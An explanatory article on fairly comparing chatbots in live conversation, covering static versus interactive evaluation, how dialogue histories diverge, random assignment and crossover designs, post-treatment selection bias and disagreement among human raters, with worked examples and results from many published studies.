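# Comparing chatbots fairly in live conversation: diverging dialogue histories and the cost of human testing

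## Testing a chatbot by talking to it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers and researchers often need to know which of two chatbots is better, for instance before they release a new version, and the most direct way to find out is to have people talk to both. This is harder to do fairly than a written exam, where every candidate answers the same questions. People react to what a chatbot writes, so two chatbots given the same opening message may soon be answering quite different messages.

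### How a chatbot writes its next reply

A conversation consists of turns, each of which is one message by one party. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the dialogue history, which is all the messages so far, and writes the next one. It keeps nothing in memory between replies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells programmers in its documentation that each request to its models is independent and stateless, so a programmer who wants the model to continue a knock-knock joke has to send the earlier lines again with the new one. Anthropic's *working with messages*, a guide to using its Claude models, states the same rule and adds that Claude need not have written the earlier replies in the history. An experimenter can therefore give a model a conversation that somebody else conducted and ask for the next message.

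In an ordinary chat, though, the model did write those earlier replies, and they affect what it writes later. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured this effect on 2,973 finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece to one of five models. They kept the user's messages, replaced every chatbot reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale of 0 to 1, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may answer differently on a second attempt. In a control on 40 selected conversations with one model, however, replacing the history raised scores well above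 those from a second attempt with the original history.

### Static and interactive evaluation

An evaluator is a person who chats with the model, judges it, or does both. In static evaluation, the evaluator judges a model's reply to a conversation written beforehand. According to *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020), researchers usually take excerpts from a collection of conversations between humans, each model writes the next message, and evaluators who never talk to the model score that message. In interactive evaluation, the evaluator judges the model in a conversation where the other party reacts to its replies, and the same person usually acts as both user and judge. Of 20 papers on open-ended chatbots that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive evaluation.

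The static procedure gives every model the same history, and nobody has to sit through a whole chat, but the evaluator sees only one reply from each model. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, give an example from a model trained on film dialogue. In the static test, the model replied "i'm sorry" to the message "you're weird", which seems sensible. In a live chat, a user wrote to the same model about feeling sad. It first replied "no", and in its next reply it apologised twice and added "i don't want to know". When the user then typed "you're weird", the model again replied "i'm sorry". This exchange is identical to the one in the static test, and only someone who had read the earlier messages could tell that the model was stuck on one phrase.

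Ghandeharioun and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on twelve models, made by training three designs on each of two collections of text, with and without an extra training signal for emotion and meaning. In the static test, crowd workers compared pairs of replies and judged 27 to 39 per cent of the pairs tied on quality. Agreement between workers was poor, at 0.18 for one collection and 0.12 for the other on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the live test, people exchanged at least three turns with a chatbot and then rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The 565 ratings showed a statistically significant benefit from the extra training signal.

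This part of their case is weaker than the example. The live result came from pooling the ratings of all twelve models, and for any single pair, the margins of error on quality overlapped. The static test did separate one pair clearly, with 41 per cent wins against 25 per cent losses. More evaluators can reduce the noise in either kind of test, but a static test would still have missed the repeated apology, however many evaluators it used.

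### Google's Meena

Google's *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) was the only paper in Finch and Choi's survey that used both procedures. It presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on social media conversations. Evaluators decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Evaluators were asked about specificity because bland replies can score well on sense alone. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" had 70 per cent of its replies marked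 sensible, more than a neural chatbot of the time.

For the static test, the Google researchers collected 1,477 conversation openings of one to three turns. They took the first turns from an earlier chatbot paper and from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, and extended many of them by a turn or two. They considered the set biased because its content depended on where the first turns came from and the longer openings were built from the shorter ones. Nearly all of it was small talk or questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to a machine, and it had no arithmetic or factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs.

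So the researchers added an interactive test. The chatbot opened with "Hi!" and the crowd worker could then talk about anything. Each conversation had to last 14 to 28 turns, with at least seven from the chatbot, and the worker answered the same two questions about each of the chatbot's replies. The researchers collected 100 conversations per model, which gave at least 700 labelled replies for each. They told the workers in advance that their partner was an experimental chatbot, so that nobody would spend the conversation trying to work out whether it was human.

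Meena scored about the same in both tests, but Cleverbot, an older chatbot, scored 56 per cent live and 44 per cent in the static test. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that Cleverbot could steer a live chat towards topics it handled well, and that greetings and goodbyes, which it also handled well, made up a good part of a 14-turn conversation. If they were right, Cleverbot did better live partly because its own replies helped determine what it was tested on. Testers could count that as a skill or a distortion, depending on what they want to know.

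The live chats also exposed a fault in Meena. In about a third of conversations, the basic version began to repeat its earlier replies towards the end. One user who asked about travel repeatedly received small variations on "I'd love to go to Japan". A three-turn opening is too short for this to happen. The researchers wrote a rule that discarded repetitive replies, and the live score rose from 74 to 79 per cent. They also acknowledged that the live test offered no way to compare two chatbots reply by reply, and that even 28 turns might be too few to test long-term memory.

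### Newer models

The chatbots in those papers are obsolete, but a good answer to one message still doesn't reliably show how well a chatbot will handle a whole conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks from existing tests into fragments. A model received either the complete task in one message or one fragment per turn from a simulated user. Average performance across 15 models was 90 per cent with the complete task and 65 per cent with the fragments. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a solution too early and then stick to it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even frontier models have this gap, although special training brought small models to between 92 and 100 per cent of their single-message performance. The size of the gap also varies by model. Among the five models that Li and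 colleagues tested, Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole task at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least when the task was split.

Those three results come from simulated users. With real people the difference can be larger, and it can alter the comparison between models. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) put 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning directly to two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They gave the same questions to people who could chat with one of the models before answering. GPT-4o on its own was ahead by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the lead shrank to nine points, or to five if they had first tried the question unaided. Users left out parts of the question, which lowered the stronger model's accuracy. They also sometimes caught mistakes, and the weaker model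 made more of them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. When given a medical scenario directly, three models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models about the scenario named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models had mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the chats, so users had both left out details and sometimes failed to pick out the right suggestion. All three models have since been superseded, and the gap may be different for their successors.

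### What evaluators judge

In studies like these, researchers can check the user's final answer. Open-ended conversation has no answer to check, so evaluators have to give an opinion. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) reports that the two most common ways to do this at the time were choosing between two replies to the same written conversation and giving a score on a scale after a live conversation.

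*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares the main methods, using conversations in which a person and a chatbot each wrote six messages. In one method, the evaluator marked each chatbot message as engaging, humanlike or interesting, or as none of these. In another, the evaluator scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The other methods asked the evaluator to choose between two models. In the first of these, the evaluator picked one of two candidate replies at every turn, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. In the second, the evaluator read two complete conversations and answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Smith and colleagues also tried this last method on conversations that each model had held with itself, which are cheaper to collect than conversations with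 people.

Smith and colleagues applied the methods to BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, and three variants they expected to be worse. One lacked the rule that kept BlenderBot's replies from being too short, one was much smaller, and one had no training on purpose-built dialogue. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred it. For the two rating methods, they calculated the win rate as how often a sample of BlenderBot's ratings would beat a sample of the other model's.

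| BlenderBot against | Choice between replies | Choice between conversations | Rating per reply | Rating per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller variant | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Variant without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was the most sensitive in every comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length stands out when two texts are side by side, and that a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. These explanations are reasonable, but they are guesses, because the study compared only three pairs of models and some figures rest on as few as 58 ratings. Evaluators' final scores followed their opinion of the last few replies more closely than their opinion of the first few, which suggests recency bias. Scores also depended heavily on the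 day, probably because the mix of available workers changed. Scores from different days therefore cannot safely be compared, and Smith and colleagues had to collect ratings for all four models at the same time.

Researchers still ask people to choose between two models, which avoids the problem of a drifting rating scale. *HAL* (2026), a project to make language models sound more human, had participants chat with two models side by side and pick the one that felt more human. The researchers calculated win rates from 326 such choices.

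### Two difficulties

The conversations differ whichever of these ways of judging is used. An evaluator who chats live with each chatbot sends them different messages, partly because the chatbots' earlier replies differ. The evaluator may then prefer one chatbot because its model is better, or because its conversation happened to be easier. Laban and Hayashi give this divergence as a reason why most earlier studies of multi-turn conversation kept to classification and short answers, which are simpler to score.

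The other difficulty is that human testing is expensive. Finch and Choi describe human judgments as slow and costly to obtain, and live chats take more of the evaluator's time than static excerpts do. Studies with real users are also harder to enlarge and repeat. Researchers have responded by testing interaction more often and relying less on human judges. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, classified 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models. The share with an interactive test rose from 9.5 per cent in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2 per cent in the same months of 2026. These tests include models working with software tools as well as models in conversation. Over the same period, the share in which humans did any of the scoring fell from 9.8 to 4.7 per cent.

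## Why two live conversations cannot be kept the same

Suppose a tenant opens a chat with the message "My boiler has broken. Help me write to my landlord." Model A asks how long the boiler has been broken and whether the landlord knows. Model B writes a complete letter straight away, which mentions that the boiler failed "recently" and politely requests a repair. The tenant tells A that the boiler broke on Monday and that the landlord has ignored two phone calls. The tenant finds B's letter too polite for a landlord who ignores calls, and asks B for a firmer version that mentions them.

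After the tenant's second message, the two histories contain different information. Only A's includes the date, and the tenant may never give it to B, because "recently" looked good enough in B's letter. The tenant has already asked B to "make it firmer", a request A will probably receive only after it writes a letter. Sending both models the same second message wouldn't help, because A has no letter to make firmer. This growing difference between two conversations that began alike is called history divergence. The chats may still end with similar letters, but the models will have worked from different messages.

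### The conversation as a chain of random draws

At any point a person might type many things and a model might write many replies, so it helps to describe both with probabilities. Let H be the dialogue history. The distribution u(· | H) gives the probability of each message the person might send after reading H. The distribution m(· | H, x) gives the probability of each reply the model might write to message x. Every round then has three steps:

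1. The person sends a message x, drawn from u(· | H).
2. The model writes a reply y, drawn from m(· | H, x).
3. Both x and y join the end of H, and the next round starts from the longer history.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation, in which x also depends on the person's goal and habits of expression. Two people who want the same thing may word it quite differently.

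The steps show why a shared opening isn't enough. The probability of a particular second message, x₂, after the opening x₁ is a sum over all the replies y that the model might have written in between:

P(x₂ | x₁) = Σ m(y | x₁) · u(x₂ | x₁, y)

Suppose A asks its questions in 90 per cent of chats and writes a letter at once in the other 10 per cent, while B does the reverse. Every tenant mentions the phone calls when asked, but only half do so after reading a letter. The calls then come up in 95 per cent of second messages to A (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) and in 55 per cent of those to B (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The tenants and the opening are the same, and only m differs.

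To compare the models, a tester also needs a score S(H) for a complete conversation, such as the user's rating at the end. The value of a model is its expected score:

V(m) = E[S(H)]

The expectation averages over the people and tasks of interest and over all the random draws within each conversation. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a chatbot's value as this expectation. It treats the conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning of an agent that acts step by step. The history is the state, the chatbot's reply is the action, and the human is the environment that responds.

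With this definition, a comparison can be fair even though the conversations differ, as long as both models face the same population of people, the same tasks, the same rules and the same scoring. The difference V(A) − V(B) is then due to the models, but the result holds only for that population. If most tenants gave every detail in their opening message, A's questions would waste a turn, and B might score higher.

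### Where the differences come from

Some causes of difference between two finished chats are a nuisance, but the person's reaction to the model is part of what the tester wants to measure. If one chatbot's hasty letter leads a tenant to leave out the date, and the final letter is worse as a result, that chatbot deserves the lower score.

An experiment with image generators gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older generator, DALL-E 2, or to one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. Each person wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce a target image and did not know which generator was at work. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which allowed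 them to divide the improvement into two parts:

- the model effect, which is the gain from giving the old prompts to the new generator
- the prompting effect, which is the further gain from the prompts that people wrote for the new generator

The model effect accounted for 51 per cent of the improvement and the prompting effect for 49 per cent. In the other version of DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without telling them. This removed 58 per cent of the improvement, so automatic rewriting was no substitute for people's own adjustments. The generators had no memory of earlier prompts, so an early image could influence a later one only through the person. This makes the result unusually clean evidence about human reactions, but it comes from image making in December 2023, and the share in conversation may be quite different.

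People also differ before the model has written anything. Some tenants describe the whole problem in their first message, and others type three words. Randomly assigning people to models balances these differences on average, but the measured gap between models still depends on who takes part. In a simple theory from Jahani and colleagues, the quality a person ends up with is 1 − k/(θs), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the person's skill and k is the cost of effort. If k is 0.1, an upgrade from θ = 0.5 to θ = 1 raises quality from 0.6 to 0.8 for someone with a skill of 0.5. For someone with a skill of 1, the same upgrade raises quality from 0.8 to 0.9, so a tester who recruited only the more skilled people would find half the difference.

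In *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested eleven chatbots on volunteers from Facebook and acknowledged that they could not guarantee every chatbot an equally hard test. They tried to make the average difficulty about equal by collecting many conversations and running all the chatbots over the same period. This evens out differences between users but not the difficulties a chatbot creates for itself, which are part of how good or bad it is.

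Conversations also diverge by chance. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the likely candidates, so even two chats between the same person and the same model would diverge. Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times with each model, using simulated users that revealed the task one fragment at a time. The gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) averaged about 50 points out of 100, more than twice the gap when the model received the whole task at once.

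In the same study, setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero shrank GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole task was in one message. When the task was given in fragments, the gap was still 29.7 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Current models are not perfectly repeatable even at this setting, and a one-token difference in an early turn can lead to larger differences later. A single pair of chats is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

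A tester could remove the differences between people by having the same tenant talk to both models, but the tenant would learn from the first chat. After A's questions, the tenant knows that the date and the phone calls matter, and will probably include them in the opening message to B, which makes B's task easier. Participants in the image experiment also improved their prompts by trial and error. Having half the tenants start with B would share the advantage between the models, but each tenant would still have done the task once before the second chat.

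### What a tester can hold fixed

Testers can remove some of this variation by fixing part of the conversation in advance, but the more they fix, the less of V(m) they measure.

| What the tester fixes | What can still differ | What the test no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| The opening message | Every reply and every later message | How people choose to begin |
| All the user's messages | The model's replies | How people react to those replies |
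| The whole history | The next reply | How people react, and how the model copes with its own earlier replies |

A fixed opening makes the first replies directly comparable, but the rest of the conversation can still diverge. Testers usually fix all the user's messages by replay, sending a model the messages recorded in an earlier conversation regardless of how it answers. In the boiler example, A would receive a complaint about a letter it never wrote. Even when the messages fit, they reflect someone's reaction to a different model. In the image experiment, a tester who had only the old prompts would have found about half of the newer generator's advantage.

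Scripted messages do not guarantee equal conversations either, if the length of the conversation depends on how well the model performs. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated scripts in which the user changes topics and adds or withdraws requirements. They ended each conversation after repeated failures, to imitate a user running out of patience. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and Mistral-Large-3 lasted 7.9, so GPT-5's average success per turn includes late turns that Mistral-Large-3 seldom reached. The researchers also measured how long each model lasted, which avoids this problem.

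Static evaluation fixes the whole dialogue history. *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models*, a 2021 review, criticizes these tests for supplying a standard history at each turn and ignoring what the system wrote before. It recommends interactive tests, which give a system the chance to detect its errors and recover from them.

Sometimes, though, researchers want to isolate the next reply. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model answers a request less well at the end of a conversation than when it gets the request alone. The researchers took requests from an existing test and put related user messages before them, making up to eight user messages in total. Each message made sense by itself, and an older version of GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies. Another model, GPT-4.1, then compared each model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's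 answer to the request alone. For nine of the ten models, the answers given in conversation had win rates below 50 per cent, so the conversation made their answers worse on average. The win rate was 47.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 40.2 per cent for GPT-5 Chat.

Graf and colleagues also tried conversation histories in which the earlier replies came from a weaker model. The scores changed but the ranking of the models usually didn't, which is reassuring for anyone who gives several models the same history. But every model was still continuing from replies it hadn't written, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same if each continued from its own history.

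### Comparing only the conversations that stayed alike

Collecting many live chats and comparing only those in which the users happened to send similar messages introduces a bias, because the model's replies shape the conversation history.

In a simpler version of the boiler example, A always asks its questions and B always writes a letter at once. Half the tenants are careful and half are in a hurry. Careful tenants get a letter worth 8 out of 10 from either model. Hurried tenants get a 6 with A, which asks for the missing facts, and a 4 with B. The average is 7 for A and 6 for B, so A is better by one point. If the tester keeps only the chats in which the second message mentions the phone calls, all of A's chats remain because A asked, but B keeps only those with careful tenants, who mention the calls unprompted. A's average is still 7 but B's rises to 8, so B wrongly appears to be the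 better model.

Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning anything that the treatment (here, the choice of model) could have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample does not remove it. They found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

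The selection can be much less obvious than a search for matching messages. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, gives the example of dropping participants who fail an attention check when one version of the experiment is more interesting than the other. Mehri and colleagues used a similar filter when they tested chatbots on Facebook volunteers, collecting 4,651 conversations but assessing only the 2,960 with at least four turns. People talked longer with better chatbots, averaging more than 12 turns with the top two and under six with the lowest-ranked. If the filter removed more of the weaker chatbots' failures, it made those chatbots look better than they were.

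Bulbulia advises researchers to measure anything they want to control for before they assign people to groups. For example, a tester can safely compare the models separately for careful and hurried tenants, as long as the tester sorts the tenants before either model replies.

### How earlier replies change later ones

An early reply becomes part of the conversation history H, so it can change both what the person says next, u(· | H), and how the model responds, m(· | H, x). The image experiment isolated the effect on the person by using generators without memory. To isolate the effect on the model, researchers have to hold the person's messages constant.

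In the split-task test of Laban and Hayashi, two models can be given the same task and still have different conversations. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later messages. A model that has seen only the target and the rate of 20 an hour may answer three hours. When it then learns about the melting, which reduces the rate to 12 an hour and makes the right answer five hours, its wrong answer is already in the history. The simulated user also chooses whichever fragment best suits the conversation so far and rewords it to fit, so each model can receive the same information by the end, but in a different order and in different words.

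Two variations help explain the lower scores. When the researchers put all the fragments into one message as a list, models kept 95 per cent of their performance on the original task, so the splitting had lost little information. In the other variation, the researchers ended the conversation with a message repeating all the fragments. On four of the six kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, against 90.9 for the list alone. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining difference of 14 points must come from the conversation before the last message.

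Liu and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the simulated user, which never corrects a wrong assumption, so the model may take the next fragment as approval of what it has already written. A real tenant who saw a false statement in the letter might well object. Liu and colleagues had another language model rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction before the tested model answered, and this recovered much of the lost performance. Their objection affects how far the scores apply to real users, since V(m) depends on how people behave, but it doesn't contradict the finding that models handle their own mistakes badly when nobody points them out.

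*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that in real conversations between people and chatbots, a model's reasoning errors, invented facts and habits of style can carry over from its earlier replies into later ones. But in many cases the earlier replies made little difference. About 36 per cent of the users' messages made sense on their own, and replacing all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of the next answer unchanged.

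When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", scores rose by an average of 0.027 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required commands to other software and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. Because replacing the replies also shortened the history, the researchers repeated the word to fill the original length in 264 conversations. The gain was 0.068, almost the same as the 0.069 with the single word.

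To find which individual replies mattered, they then selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse with the split task than with the whole one. In each conversation, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages that followed, and let the model write all its later replies again. They repeated this for each reply before the last. At least one of these edits raised the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 per cent). On average, 31.5 per cent of the edits in a conversation raised the score, 10.8 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. Replies close to the end mattered no more than earlier ones.

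The figure of 63.7 per cent overstates the influence of the history. All 237 conversations had gone badly, and each got about six new attempts, so some would have improved by luck. When the researchers repeated the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. For a better measure, they took 40 conversations with one small model, Qwen3-14B, and compared each edit with a fresh attempt that left the history unchanged. The edits still raised the score by an average of 0.085. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the fresh attempt, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

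Both results, for all the earlier replies and for single ones, hold the user's messages fixed, so they measure how a model's replies affect its own later replies but not how they affect the person. A tenant who asked for a letter and received the reply "Acknowledged" would not have sent the next message in the recording.

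## Comparing models on separate conversations

The simplest way to handle diverging histories is to accept them. The tester assigns each person and task to a model at random, lets every conversation take its course, and compares the average scores. Each model works from its own history, so its scores reflect people's reactions to the model and the effects of its own mistakes.

### Why random assignment works

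Every tenant with a broken boiler has two possible scores, one from the chat they would have with A and one from the chat they would have with B. The tester sees only one of them. Because a random draw decides which, the tenants who get A are on average like the tenants who get B, and so

E[average score with A] − E[average score with B] = V(A) − V(B)

Nothing in this argument requires two transcripts to share a single message. In the earlier example, careful tenants got an 8 with either model and hurried tenants got a 6 with A and a 4 with B, a true difference of one point. If the tester has two tenants of each kind and picks two of the four at random for A, there are six equally likely outcomes:

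| Tenants who talk to A | Number of ways | A's average | B's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| One of each | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Both hurried | 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The average difference is (4 + 4 × 1 − 2) / 6 = 1, which is correct, so the estimate is unbiased. But one experiment in six puts B ahead by two points, and a tester who runs only one experiment can't tell which of the six it is. Lopsided splits become rarer as the number of tenants grows.

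The tester also has to keep the groups comparable after random assignment. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each of the four groups in their medical study. Between 20 and 30 people dropped out of each group, with no sign that the choice of model was the reason. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because GPT-4o or Llama 3 failed to respond, so their results describe those models only when the service is working.

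### One model per person, or all of them

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), each of 502 participants talked to one of 12 chatbots, each of which paired one of three language models with one of four sets of standing instructions. The researchers gave each person only one chatbot to prevent carry-over effects, in which one conversation changes how a person behaves in the next. Someone who has just told a chatbot too much may well be more guarded with another. But with this design, differences between people add noise to every comparison.

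In a crossover design, each person talks to every model in random order, and the tester compares each person's own scores. A harsh judge is harsh to both models, so the harshness cancels out. Suppose the scores for each model have variance σ² and one person's two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the estimated difference is then

- 2σ²/n with n different people for each model
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with the same n people for both models.

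With a correlation of 0.5, a crossover reaches the same precision with half as many conversations. It needs a quarter as many people, because each person has two conversations.

The tester has to analyse the differences within each person to get this benefit. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, reviewed 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and high eye pressure. In 72 per cent of them, the investigators reported the results as if different patients had received each treatment.

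Random order deals with some effects of having a second conversation but not all. People may be tired or more practised by then, whichever model they meet. Let p₁ and p₂ be the effects of coming first and second, let c_A be the effect of meeting A first on the later score for B, and let c_B be the effect of meeting B first on the later score for A. The expected difference between a person's scores for A and B is

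- V(A) − V(B) + p₁ − p₂ − c_A for people who start with A
- V(A) − V(B) + p₂ − p₁ + c_B for people who start with B.

If half the people start with each model, the average difference is V(A) − V(B) + (c_B − c_A)/2. Position effects cancel, but carry-over effects cancel only if they are equally strong in both directions.

In the boiler example it is not. Hurried tenants who start with A then give B the same facts, so B scores 6 with them instead of 4. Those who start with B learn nothing from it. Across all tenants, A averages 7 in either order, while B averages 7 when it goes second and 6 when it goes first. The crossover therefore gives a difference of half a point, although the true difference is one point.

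In a drug trial, investigators can insert a "washout" period, long enough for the first drug to stop working, but a tester can't make a tenant forget a conversation. A new task for the second chat stops the tenant from reusing details from the first, but the tenant may still have learned to give more detail. Li, Yu and colleagues report that testing the data for carry-over, and discarding the second period if carry-over appears, gives biased estimates. They cite some statisticians who think investigators should use a crossover only when they expect little carry-over.

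Having actors play a fixed role reduces the problem. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an actor playing a patient had two text consultations, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, in random order and without being told which was which. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) used the same design for 105 scenarios, and three specialists rated each of the 210 consultations. The actor may tell the story better the second time, but the doctor and the chatbot benefit from this equally often.

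Real users don't follow a script, so they may say different things to each model. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), family caregivers talked to four models in random order, for five minutes each, and rated each model's empathy. A good question from the first model could have changed what a caregiver told the other three.

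### Why turns are not independent

Some testers collect a rating for every reply, as Google did with Meena. Ten ratings from one conversation provide less information than ten ratings from ten conversations, because they share a person, a topic and the consequences of any early mistake. If each conversation supplies k ratings and the correlation between them is w, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)w times what it would be for independent ratings. With ten ratings per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the average of a thousand ratings from 100 conversations is only as precise as the average of about 357 independent ratings.

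In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) treated turns as independent and checked this assumption on conversations in which people chose between several models' replies. A model chosen at one turn had no consistent advantage at the next, although ties were probably concentrated in certain workers' conversations. This check could detect a link between neighbouring turns, but a generous or harsh worker affects all the turns in a conversation.

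Their test of one model at a time shows how much this can matter. Workers approved 94 per cent of the replies from the smallest of four models and 83 to 87 per cent of the replies from the others. When workers saw the models' replies side by side, they preferred those of a larger version of that smallest model. Each model's score was based on about 126 replies from only 11 to 13 conversations. With so few conversations, one worker who rejects every reply can lower a model's score by seven or eight percentage points.

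A simple remedy is to average the ratings within each conversation and then compare those averages, or compare each person's averages if people had several conversations. This also stops long conversations from counting more than short ones, which would be a problem because people tend to talk longer with chatbots they like.

### How much users disagree

Two people can have very different experiences with the same model, even when each conversation gets only one score. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine models. Workers chose either a mathematics problem to be tutored on or a document to write, such as an email or a blog post, and the researchers assigned the model at random. The chats lasted more than 20 minutes on average. Workers then rated the interaction from 1 to 10, and those who had written a document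 also rated the document.

Some workers happened to get the same model for the same problem or topic. The table shows how often their ratings differed.

| Rating | Pairs of workers | Ratings differed | Differed by more than one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, documents | 186 | 78.5% | 41.9% |
| Finished document | 186 | 74.2% | 42.5% |
| Interaction, tutoring | 34 | 85.3% | 55.9% |

The disagreement went beyond taste, since in 35.3 per cent of the tutoring pairs one worker reached the right answer and the other didn't. Bean and colleagues saw an extreme case in their medical study, where two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

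The differences between models were often smaller than those between users. In the document task, seven of the nine models had average interaction ratings within 0.37 points of each other (8.45 to 8.82), with 51 conversations per model. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for the difference between two such averages would be about 0.6 points either way. Larger differences were still visible in the document task, where the other two models, both from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, averaged 7.45 and 5.92, and in tutoring, where the averages ran from 5.61 to 8.41.

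Dou and colleagues also filtered the tutoring results in a way that Montgomery and colleagues warn against, by excluding chats in which the tutor gave away the solution in its first reply. This left 33 of the 50 conversations with Phi-3 medium and at least 49 with each of the larger companies' best-known models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the remaining chats, Phi-3 medium's students had the highest share of correct answers, at 78.8 per cent, although they gave it one of the lowest ratings. The filter matters little for the study's purpose, which was to test simulated users, but it makes the figures a poor guide to which model tutors better.

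### A live test that gave the same result twice

Some of the disagreement comes from people using a rating scale differently, and some from workers who don't try. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) designed a live test to deal with both in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They ran it on ten chatbots, made up of five older designs, each with and without a persona (a short list of statements about an invented personality).

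Each crowd worker had six conversations in random order, five with chatbots under test and one with a deliberately bad chatbot, without knowing which was which. The worker chose a topic, wrote at least ten messages, and then rated seven statements on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which was recorded as a number from 0 to 100. The statements covered whether the chatbot was interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, repetitive and obviously a robot, and whether it stayed on topic.

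The bad chatbot picked its replies at random from a collection of dialogues and replaced some of the words in each with words from another dialogue. One of its replies was "Oh, how nice. do you do for you have?" The researchers discarded all of a worker's ratings unless the worker rated the bad chatbot significantly differently from the other five (p < 0.05). A worker who gives everything a high score would pass a check that uses only good conversations, but would fail this one. Workers did not have to agree with each other to pass.

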